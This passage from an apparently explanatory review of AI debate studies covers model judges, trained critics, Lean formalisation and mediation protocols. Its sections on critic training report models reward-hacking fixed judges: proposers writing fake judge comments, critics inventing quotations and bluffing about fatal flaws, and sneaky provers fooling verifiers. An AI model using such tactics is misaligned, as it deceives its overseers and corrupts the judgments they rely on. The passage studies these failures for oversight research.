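In all these studies, the dishonest side was a person or model assigned an answer to defend. None of the studies trained debaters to win against human judges, so no debater could learn over thousands of debates which ambiguous phrases people misread. Khan and colleagues came closest by optimising debaters for persuasiveness, but did not look for skill in using ambiguity. Michael and colleagues say their debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies. Carro and colleagues describe their results as evidence about average claims, not about the worst claims a debater could steer towards.

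The studies also left out most of the rules designed to deal with ambiguous language. Judges read a whole debate and gave one verdict. The debates didn't narrow to a disputed subclaim, and no one could cross-examine an earlier copy of a debater. No experiment gave some judges an argument that relies on a word changing meaning and other judges an equally fluent argument whose words keep the same meaning. Only Michael and colleagues counted mistakes caused by differences in meaning, and they found two.

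Training debaters with human judges would take a lot of time. At the 11 minutes per session that Rahman and colleagues report, 10,000 verdicts would take more than 1,800 hours, and the judges couldn't already know the answers. Researchers have therefore mostly used language models as judges in training.

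## Do model judges reward sound argument or rhetoric?

Model judges are fast and cheap. Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate training, had a language model write 50 solutions to one question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. A model judge assessed all 50,000 resulting debates for about three dollars.

Judges also have more and more to read. Google DeepMind researchers note in their blog post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that an AI agent can produce millions of tokens (word fragments) in one attempt at a task. They expect developers to use each generation of models to judge the training of the next. People would write the rules of the debate and audit the results, but not judge individual answers.

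The judge usually stays fixed while the debaters train on its verdicts, so its mistakes are not corrected during training. Reward hacking is when a model earns reward by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task well, and judge hacking is the form that exploits a judge's errors. The DeepMind researchers suspect that debaters trained hard enough against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will find such errors unless something else in the training prevents it.

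### Order, length and tone

Some of these errors have nothing to do with the argument. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that model judges often favoured an answer based on whether it came first or second. This preference was stronger in debates than when judges answered alone or heard one consultant. Showing judges both orders did not make them significantly more accurate, so the paper recommended randomising the order instead. Debaters then can't count on the better position, though some honest ones will still lose because of their position.

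Speaking second can also help a debater, who has then read what the first one wrote. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between debates where both sides wrote at once and those where they took turns. But Carro and colleagues avoided turn-taking debates in their 2026 experiments, citing evidence from their own 2025 work on subjective questions that this format can bias the judge towards the second speaker. Subjective questions may leave more room for this bias, because the judge has no correct answer to find.

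In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the August 2026 paper behind the blog post, researchers trained a model to criticise solutions to mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker model judge rejected them. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critiques became much longer, the critic soon won on almost every problem, and the accuracy of the solutions collapsed. The researchers attributed this to the judge's preference for long texts. Limiting each critique to 50, 100 or 150 words fixed the problem.

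The trained critic's critiques sounded confident even when they had to be short, with bold type, capital letters and insistent claims that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. When the limit was 150 words, the critiques became more aggressive and could occasionally dominate the debate, but the solutions remained about as accurate.

These observations show what critics learned to do, but not how much each feature of their writing influenced the judge. A longer critique may contain more objections, and a critic may use capitals most when it has found a real mistake. Measuring the effect of length or tone alone would require giving the judge versions of the same argument that differ only in that feature.

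Model judges also have biases that depend on who is arguing. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), GPT-4-Turbo agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant defended the correct answer only half the time. In the study by Kenton and colleagues, Google's Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 as a weaker debater than its general ability would suggest. The researchers speculated that models prefer text from their own model family.

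### Do stronger debaters make judges more accurate?

Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate when the judges couldn't see the story under debate. Other early experiments had less consistent results.

In a 2023 progress update, the AI company Anthropic described training versions of its model Claude 2 to debate such stories. Each debater wrote one statement without seeing the other's. The researchers also trained the judge by showing it the correct answers to a separate set of questions. Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that never saw the debaters' arguments stayed at about 67%. The judge was not clearly more accurate with more persuasive debaters, so its own training probably explains much of the improvement. Its accuracy fell sharply when one debater was stronger than the other, though the drop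 was smaller after training.

Kenton and colleagues tested more subjects, including mathematics, science and logic, and in most of them the judge could see everything the debaters saw. They measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, which are used in chess to estimate players' strength from who beats whom. Every debater had a higher rating when it defended the correct answer. Stronger debaters made judges only slightly more accurate. When nothing was hidden from the judge, the advantage of defending the correct answer did not clearly grow with the debaters' skill.

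The study also compared debate with letting the judge answer without help. Debate helped a GPT-3.5 judge on the text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, but made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did better on its own. So did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself and so had no stronger model to learn from.

These debaters had to defend an assigned answer. Kenton and colleagues also had models defend their own answers, which were correct in 71–88% of cases, depending on the type of question. Judges found consultants equally convincing whether their answers were right or wrong. When the model faced an opponent, judges were much better at rejecting wrong answers but slightly worse at accepting right ones. This matters for training because accepting a wrong answer rewards the model for giving it.

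Arnesen and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to debate, rewarding it according to how confident the judge was in its side after each speech. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had trained on human verdicts, partly to stop it agreeing with consultants so readily. As the debaters learned to win, the judge's accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points, even though nobody told the debaters which answers were correct. Training consultants to win did not make the judge more accurate.

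The judge in this experiment could read only the parts of a story that the debaters quoted. One debate between trained models was about whether a family was travelling to colonise planets as missionaries or to make money. One debater quoted a character who wanted to build a community and have many children. The other replied that the remark was about reproduction, not colonisation. Software had confirmed that the quotation was genuine, but the judge still had to decide what it meant.

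Arnesen and colleagues also had two consultants argue opposite sides without seeing each other's arguments, then gave the judge both arguments. This closed most of the accuracy gap between debate and consultancy. The judge apparently benefited mainly from hearing both sides, and less from the debaters' replies to each other.

### When the judge checks the critic

Debate helps some model judges and not others, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, investigated why. A model called the proposer wrote a program or solved a logic puzzle. A second copy of the model, the critic, said whether the answer was right. Both then argued their positions, and a weaker judge decided whether to accept the answer. The judge saw the whole task, and neither debater had to defend something it thought was false. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the proposer argued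 for its answer without a critic.

The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning with grids. They scored judges by macro-F1 because plain accuracy can be misleading. For wrong answers, F1 is

2c / (2c + a + r),

where c is the number of wrong answers the judge rejects, a is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and r is the number of right answers it rejects. The researchers calculated the same score for right answers and averaged the two. If 70 of 100 answers are right and the judge accepts everything, its accuracy is 70%. But its F1 is 82% for right answers and zero for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 41%.

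Five pairs of debaters and judges gave these results:

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge checked the answer, in consultancy and in debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
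| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

With simpler instructions for the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen models fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points, because the judge did better in consultancy. The significant gains range from about 7 to 16 points and came mainly from judges rejecting more wrong answers. In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted was 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points lower, while the share of right answers they rejected hardly changed.

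The researchers identified two conditions for debate to help. First, the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the two pairings where debate did not help, the critic was barely better or slightly worse at this than a judge that saw only the answer. In all five pairings, the model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that alone isn't enough.

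The second condition is that the judge must check what the critic says. Suppose a critic claims that a program fails when its input is an empty list. The judge can trace the program on an empty list and see whether it fails. Or it can write that "the critic has identified a problem with empty lists, but the proposer disagrees" and choose a side without checking. It would then be judging only how credible each side sounds, so rhetoric could easily influence it.

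The last column of the table shows how often judges who reached the right verdict had worked through the answer themselves. Adding a critic made the gpt-oss judge less careful: it did this in 82% of the consultancies but only 31% of the debates. Its rate was 16% when judges saw only each side's opening statement.

Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. The successful judges may also have been more capable. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe the result as a threshold of ability that the judge has to reach, and report that the same three pairings also improved on mathematics.

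Checking arguments also doesn't help if the judge does it badly. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that asking judges to reason before giving a verdict either made no difference or made them less accurate. They suspected that weak judges relied on their own poor reasoning and disregarded the debaters' better arguments.

Rebuttals made no measurable difference in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In the successful pairings, judges who read only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who read the whole debate 94–99% of the time. This fits the results of Arnesen and colleagues, and it raises the question of whether the rules in earlier sections help, since recursion and cross-examination both depend on what happens after the opening. But the result may not apply to disputes over ambiguous words, because a debater may not reveal what such a word means until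 somebody challenges it, while a counterexample to a program can fit in one statement.

### Training critics to win

The critics in that study received no reward for winning and could agree with the proposer. Most of their mistakes were accepting wrong answers rather than inventing flaws. A critic that learns to win may behave very differently.

Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating many answers and selecting those the judge rated highest. Without a critic, this selection made the proposer win more often on programming questions but made its answers less accurate. With a critic, it made the answers more accurate. Selecting the critiques that worked best against the proposer as well had no measurable effect, but the main analysis had only 28 questions in three subjects and could easily have missed a small effect. Rebuttals raised accuracy on programming questions and logic puzzles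 but lowered it on mathematical proofs.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports a full training experiment. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both proposer and critic, with different instructions for each role, and could reason privately before writing. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. It gave eight verdicts on each debate. If six favoured the proposer, the proposer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

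The researchers knew the correct answers, but used them in training only in one comparison group. On problems that the model had not trained on, the results were:

| What the proposer's reward depended on | Highest accuracy | What happened with further training |
|---|---|---|
| The judge, without a critic | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the reward kept rising |
| The judge, after reading a critique | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
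| The correct answer | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by using a judge instead of the correct answers. The gain is only about two percentage points, and the researchers consider the stability more important. Stability matters because developers outside an experiment don't have the correct answers, so they can't tell when to stop training.

Without a critic, the proposer learned to write comments as though they came from the judge or an opponent, and by 60% of the way through training it did this in almost every answer. Meanwhile, the judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and the judge began to repeat the proposer's steps and accept claims without justification. With a critic, the proposer did not develop the same tricks, although it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The judge continued to work through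 the solution in detail.

The critic learned two main strategies. The first was to point out steps that the proposer had skipped or not justified, which often convinced the judge. The second was to complain that the problem's wording was ambiguous, for instance about whether a number had to be real or could be complex. This changed some of the judge's eight verdicts, but rarely most of them. Complaining about ambiguity is a milder form of a tactic from OpenAI's physics debates, where dishonest debaters pretended not to understand a clear phrase.

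Telling the critic to be honest did not prevent this. One set of instructions called it an "Honest Broker" that should confirm correct solutions, while another told it to present the strongest evidence against the proposer. The critic ended up behaving the same way with both. It often conceded early in training but rarely did later, since it received more reward when the judge rejected the solution.

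The researchers then weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning privately and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic now mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution or claiming that the proposer had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. Adding a rebuttal brought the proposer's accuracy close to what it had been with the normal judge and no rebuttal, even though the proposer's rebuttals were full of capital letters and accusations. A rebuttal had made no difference with the normal judge.

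### Better answers from a misled judge

Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the proposer's answers became more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections, and this reward hacking got worse during training.

The DeepMind researchers point out that Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which their model could already solve, and that the judge could already recognise most correct solutions. They think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. If a critic meets few wrong solutions and gets no reward for conceding, it may learn mainly to attack correct ones. But the experiments disagree less than they seem to, because critics in both learned to mislead the judge, and the DeepMind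 team needed word limits to control this.

Answers can improve while the judge gets worse, as long as the judge still accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and these rates fall to 50% and 10% after the critic learns to sound alarming. The judge now rejects half of all right answers, but a right answer is still 40 percentage points more likely to earn a reward than a wrong one, so the proposer still has an incentive to solve the problem correctly. If the critic became so convincing that the judge rejected everything, this incentive would disappear, which may be what happened in the runs without word limits.

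The DeepMind researchers do not necessarily see a dishonest critic as a failure, because after training developers would keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. The blog post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares the critic to a defence lawyer who argues for a client regardless of guilt, and accepts that the critic may lie. This is a weaker goal than that of Barnes and colleagues, who wanted honesty to be the best strategy for both debaters.

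It may also make the model more deceptive in other situations. The proposer and critic share one set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so the model that learns to solve problems also learns to bluff. The researchers measured the model's mathematical accuracy and how well the judge assessed it, but did not test whether the model became more deceptive elsewhere. They suggest future work on behaviour such as deception.

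### Truth, or whatever the judge believes

These experiments support both an optimistic and a pessimistic reading. Competition between debaters may reward truth, because a false answer has a flaw that an opponent can expose. It may instead reward whatever the judge believes, in which case debaters will learn to persuade the judge by any means that works.

The pessimistic reading describes the reward correctly, since debaters in these experiments got nothing for being right unless the judge agreed. But this doesn't matter if being right is also the easiest way to convince the judge.

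Early in training, giving correct answers is often the easiest way to earn reward from a model judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* told the proposer to give wrong answers, but it soon stopped following the instruction and learned to solve the problems, because correct answers earned more reward. This happened even without a critic, though the proposer trained that way later learned tricks and its accuracy fell. Training with a judge alone can therefore improve accuracy for a while, and adding a critic keeps tricks from earning more reward than further improvement.

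One advantage of tricks is that they work on many questions. When the researchers trained models on a fifth of the problems, the models' skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems more easily than their skill at mathematics. The researchers suggest that a judge makes similar errors from one question to the next, whereas each kind of problem needs its own mathematics.

Another experiment in the paper tested how hard it is to persuade a judge of the truth. The researchers first rewarded the critic for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this reasonably well. They then rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. Its ability to classify solutions did not make it good at convincing this judge, and it improved only slowly. The researchers don't know why, but suspect that the judge's verdicts were either too erratic to learn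 from or too hard to change.

The evidence that model judges reward sound argument is strongest where they can check the answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a judge in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, could solve about 67% of the mathematics problems without help. Successful judges could test a critic's counterexample, while those that summarised the arguments instead gained nothing from debate. The paper also cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games by Engels and colleagues, in which debate did best for a given difference in skill between the overseer and the system it oversees. But every method succeeded less often as that system became stronger.

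A judge has less to check in a dispute about what somebody meant. It can dismiss a complaint about real and complex numbers if it works out that the answer is the same for both, but it can't do this for "Should we interview Eve?" or for a phrase whose meaning decides the question. To test debate on such questions, the DeepMind researchers suggest using a more powerful model's verdicts in place of correct answers. That could reveal tricks that fool only the weaker judge, but not errors both models share.

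Length limits on critiques also make it harder to explain what a word means, as they did in the physics debates. The DeepMind researchers acknowledge that a critic limited to 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle mistake. A dishonest critic needs far fewer words to claim that a solution contains a fatal error.

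## Would a stricter medium remove the problem?

A critic could not bluff about having found a fatal mistake if the rules required evidence that a program can check, such as an exact quotation, an input that makes the code fail, or a formal proof. Some rules of this kind cover only the evidence and leave the rest of the argument in free text, while others replace the whole argument with code.

### Checked quotations

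The mildest rule is to have software check that a debater's quotations match the source word for word. Several of the experiments with hidden stories used this rule. It stops debaters from inventing quotations, which the critic in the DeepMind experiment did when its judge was weak.

But a genuine quotation can still mislead. Suppose a character in a story says, "I would trust Captain Hale with my life, if he were ever sober." A debater can quote "I would trust Captain Hale with my life", and the quotation will pass the check. The opponent can correct the false impression by quoting the rest of the sentence. Correcting it is harder when the missing context is spread over the whole story. If the narrator is a liar, for example, there may be no short passage that shows it, and the opponent would then have to explain it in words that the software doesn't check.

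The rule also depends on having a source that settles the question. No text settles whether Eve will be good at the job, and even an accurate quotation will be wrong if the paper it comes from is wrong.

### Arguments in labelled parts

A stricter rule makes debaters write their arguments as a graph of labelled items, with links showing which item supports which. ASPIC+, a framework from research on formal argumentation, distinguishes between attacks on an argument's premises, on its conclusion, and on the step between them. Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, used this idea in a system called CHAL, where a language model acts as adjudicator and rules on each dispute.

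Every debater in CHAL lists its definitions, assumptions, evidence and claims as separate numbered items, and gives each one a strength between 0 and 1. No item can be stronger than the weakest item it depends on. The dishonest argument about the iceberg might look like this:

- **D1 (definition).** "Displacement" means the volume of ice below the waterline.
- **E1 (evidence, uses D1).** When the air escapes, the displacement increases.
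- **A1 (assumption, uses D1).** If the displacement increases, the water spills.
- **C1 (claim, uses E1 and A1).** The water spills.

Because D1 counts only the ice, the opponent can now attack A1 directly. If the adjudicator agrees and the strength of A1 falls to 0.2, C1 can't be stronger than 0.2 either. The debater could rewrite D1 to include the air, but everyone would see the change, and E1 would then be false.

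Linking claims to labelled items, such as a definition D1, serves some of the purpose of cross-examination without requiring a copy of a debater. But the items are still written in ordinary language, so a definition can itself be ambiguous. A debater can also link a claim to D1 and then use the defined word in another sense.

The format also creates work. With two debaters who each raise three challenges a round, the adjudicator has to rule on 30 disputes in five rounds, whereas recursion needs one verdict. Debaters also have a reason to add claims. CHAL calculates the strength of the overall thesis as

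average strength of the claims × n/(n + 1),

where n is the number of claims. Two claims with a strength of 0.9 give 0.60, while six claims that average 0.75 give 0.64. Giovannelli and Kent wanted to reward broad arguments, but a debater can also gain by adding weaker ones.

The tests of CHAL used questions without an accepted answer, such as whether free will exists, with OpenAI's o4-mini in every role. An "Empiricist" debated a "Supernaturalist" ten times under each of three sets of instructions, which told the adjudicator to score arguments on logic alone, ethics alone, or both. The Empiricist did better when logic counted, whether alone or with ethics. The Supernaturalist did better when only ethics counted, although the arguments were similar. Adding a third debater with another philosophy made all the debaters' final positions vary less from one debate to the next.

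Even with separate definitions, the adjudicator's values still determined who won. Since the questions had no known answers, the experiments could not show whether the format makes judges more accurate.

### Code and formal proof

A computer can settle some disputes without a judge, for instance by running a program on the input that a critic says will make it fail. In mathematics, proof assistants such as Lean accept a proof only if every step follows from their rules.

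Formal proof removes two of the problems with debate. A symbol can't change its meaning between steps, because it has one definition throughout. Obfuscated arguments also fail, because a proof checker such as Lean rejects a proof with a gap even if neither debater can explain what is wrong.

But somebody first has to translate the question. Suppose four doctors share the night shifts for four weeks, each working every night of one week, and one of them asks whether the rota is fair. A debater who wants to defend it proposes that a rota is fair if

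N(i) = N(j) for all doctors i and j,

where N(i) is the number of nights that doctor i works. Each doctor works seven nights, so the statement is true and easy to prove. The opponent can suggest other definitions:

| A rota is fair if | Is this rota fair? |
|---|---|
| everyone works the same number of nights | Yes, seven each |
| everyone also works the same number of Saturday and Sunday nights | Yes, two each |
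| in addition, nobody works more than four nights in a row | No, everyone works seven in a row |

The judge now has a valid proof that the rota is fair and another that it isn't. To choose between them, the judge has to decide what the doctor meant by "fair", or should have meant. Lean can't help with this, because in the formal statements "fair" is only a label for whatever definition follows it.

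Mathematicians have the same difficulty with questions that seem much more precise. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes a question by the mathematician Paul Erdős that an AI system answered with a proof in Lean. The question was vague as worded on the website that collects his problems. An early proof settled one version, but it wasn't clear whether Erdős had meant that version. People considered the problem fully solved only after a further proof in January 2026.

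Trying to formalise a question can also improve it. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of unsolved problems written in Lean, distinguishes between mistakes in translation, gaps in the original wording, and original statements that don't express what their author intended. Several attempts to formalise another of Erdős's questions, number 978, led to a better version of the question. A debate could benefit in the same way, since a debater who has to define "fair" reveals which meaning the argument depends on.

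### How often does translation change the meaning?

Language models can translate mathematics into Lean, but Lean checks only that the result is well formed, not that it means the same as the original. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on 227 statements from university textbooks. Its main system was an agent based on GPT-5.2 that could search Lean's library and try out its translations. Lean accepted the agent's translations of 198 statements (87.2%), but two model judges agreed that the meaning was right for only 131 (57.7% of all 227).

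Three people reviewed each of the other 67 translations, and for 54 of them, a majority found that the translation had changed the meaning. So at least 27% of the translations that Lean accepted were wrong.

One of the statements was that any nonempty set of square matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. A mathematician would assume that every matrix in the set has an inverse, but Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. A set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets both conditions in the formal version but does not contain the identity, so the translation is false. The three reviewers scored this translation 10, 5 and 2, which shows how easily people can miss such a mistake.

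Lean's error messages helped GPT-5.2 produce many more correct translations, but also many more incorrect ones that Lean accepted. Without any tools, the model produced 54 translations that Lean accepted, and the judges rejected nine of them. With the error messages, it produced 203, and the judges rejected 76. A model that revises its translation until Lean accepts it may end up with a different statement from the original.

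Newer models appear to make far fewer mistakes. Lean accepted about 95% of the translations that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote without tools. GPT-5.2, this time judging alone, rejected 54 of those, but a review by two newer models found only four real errors among them. Most of the other rejections were the judge's mistakes. But the review didn't cover translations that the judge had accepted, and the two translating models may have seen the textbooks in training. Claude Opus 5.5 also did part of the reviewing.

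Textbook statements are also precise to begin with. *OEIS Open* (2026), which studies conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, explains that these are relatively safe to translate because they involve only whole numbers and elementary operations. Most questions for debate are much less like arithmetic.

*The Faithfulness Gap*, a workshop paper by Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), proposes checking a formal translation by its consequences. A language model reads the original and lists statements that should follow from it and others that should not, and Lean tests which ones follow from the translation. The method caught 89.6% of the mistranslations in a test set that the researchers built, compared with 63.3% for a language model judging the translations directly. But the model that writes the lists could misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way as the translator.

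*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes a larger project in which models checked each other. Meta announced in spring 2026 that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, and had relied mainly on other AI models to check the meaning. It claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy, who took part in the Lean community's discussion of the project, could not find a single one of those formalisations without a fatal error.

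### Can a translator know when to refuse?

Some sentences should not be translated at all. Bastounis and colleagues imagine a textbook that defines n as the smallest natural number for which some equation has no solution in natural numbers, then defines r as 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. If the equation is x + y = n, then x = n and y = 0 is always a solution, so neither n nor r is defined.

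Lean's library defines the smallest member of an empty set of natural numbers as 0. A translation that uses this convention makes n equal to 0 and r equal to 1, and Lean accepts the proof even though r doesn't exist. This is like judging "The King of France is bald" by letting "the King of France" refer to some default person.

Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can decide for every such equation whether n exists. This would be true even if the program could solve the halting problem, the standard example of a problem that no computer can solve. The result rules out a perfect automatic translator, but a program might still handle most definitions that people write.

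### A valid proof next to a wrong explanation

A valid Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the accompanying explanation is right, even when the formal statement is. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The faulty proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0 instead of 1. The model instead used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. A person told only that Lean has verified the proof might then trust the faulty version.

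Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches in a much more important case. OpenAI had announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. It published the proof both as a paper and in Lean. One estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest version in Lean needs five and so proves less. Another estimate differs in both its bound and its method. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the main theorem and do not claim that the paper is wrong, but they argue that the code can't be used to verify the paper's intermediate steps.

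In a debate, the judge will read the explanation of a proof and not its code. A dishonest debater could present a valid proof of a true claim alongside an explanation that suggests a different claim. The opponent would have to use ordinary language to point out the difference.

### Training models to write clearly

Another approach leaves models free to write in ordinary language but rewards them for writing answers that a weaker reader can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this on school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained a small verifier to predict whether solutions were correct, a "helpful" prover to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover to write incorrect ones that fooled it.

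During training, the helpful prover solved more problems and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also got better at checking the helpful prover's solutions, although the training had used only the small verifier. But they got worse at checking the sneaky prover's solutions. For ordinary use, developers can discard the sneaky prover. In a debate, though, the same training could also make a dishonest debater more convincing.

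Models trained to write clearly also solve fewer problems than models trained only to be correct, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues called the "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, propose avoiding it with two models. The first learns only to solve problems, and the second, a "translator", rewrites its solutions so that a weaker system can check them, without changing the answers. In their theoretical game, the translator's best strategy is to write solutions that are both faithful to the originals and easy to check.

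This might make a correct argument easier to follow, but it leaves words as ambiguous as before. A small verifier may also accept a phrase that most readers would misunderstand.

### Mediation instead of opposition

Debaters might have less reason to exploit ambiguity if they weren't trying to win. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol called Disagreement Resolution, which is based on ideas from human mediation. Two models answer a question independently. If they disagree, they look for the crux, which is the premise or step that their disagreement depends on. After each turn, each model can keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker judge then gives the final answer.

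The researchers compared this with debates in which both models had to defend their first answers. They used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed and one was right. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, and their average accuracy was:

| What the judge saw | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
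| Two separate arguments | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| A debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Disagreement Resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |

Disagreement Resolution beat debate by 12.9 points on average and scored higher in 10 of the 12 combinations of models, judges and question sets. More than half of this lead came from debate doing worse than showing the judge two separate arguments. With the first pair of models, separate arguments also beat Disagreement Resolution.

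The judge contributed very little to these results. The models reached agreement at least 96% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted 605 of the 607 answers on which they agreed. A judge who always chose the stronger model's answer would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than with Disagreement Resolution. Disagreement Resolution's advantage over debate also reversed with stronger judges, who did about three points better with debate.

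If both models in Disagreement Resolution settle on the wrong answer, the judge will almost certainly accept it. Jiang and colleagues call this an "agreement trap". They assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and they acknowledge that their method, like debate, is vulnerable to a dishonest model. But debate was designed for models that might be dishonest. It rewards the opponent for exposing a lie, whereas in Disagreement Resolution the other model may be persuaded by it.

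Looking for a crux, much like Chalmers's method for verbal disputes, should still be a good way to deal with ambiguity. The experiments didn't test this, because they used exam questions whose answers didn't depend on choosing a meaning.

### Questions that have no formal version

The strictest media work best when people already agree on what the question means, but developers want to use debate on many questions where that agreement is missing. Li and colleagues' example of the agent that writes up only its most surprising statistic raises such a question. A proof assistant could confirm every calculation in the agent's paper, and the paper would still be misleading. The objection is that the agent chose its result after seeing the data. Whether that was acceptable depends on what the paper claims and what its readers will assume.

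Plans are hard to formalise because nobody can list in advance everything that matters. A formal definition of a good holiday, written before Alice and Bob's debate, would probably have left out the late passport. Alice could mention it because the debate was in ordinary language.

With questions of value, the choice of definition can decide the answer, as it did for the rota. Someone who lets a debater write the definition lets the debater make most of the decision. Writing the definition themselves is safer, but they may want help deciding what "fair" should mean, which is another question for debate in ordinary language.

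The judge also has to understand the answer. Bastounis and colleagues mention a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, recently produced by Anthropic. They also quote a declaration, started by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, a leading prize in mathematics, that calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A mathematician can still learn from such a proof that the theorem is true, but a manager who gets a verified "yes" to "Should we interview Eve?" doesn't know what to ask her or whether the answer would be different if the job changed.

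Debaters can still use strict media for parts of an argument. In the rota example, a program can count the nights while the debaters argue about what is fair. This leaves the judge with less to read and fewer places where a debater can hide a mistake. But questions that depend on what a word means remain in ordinary language.
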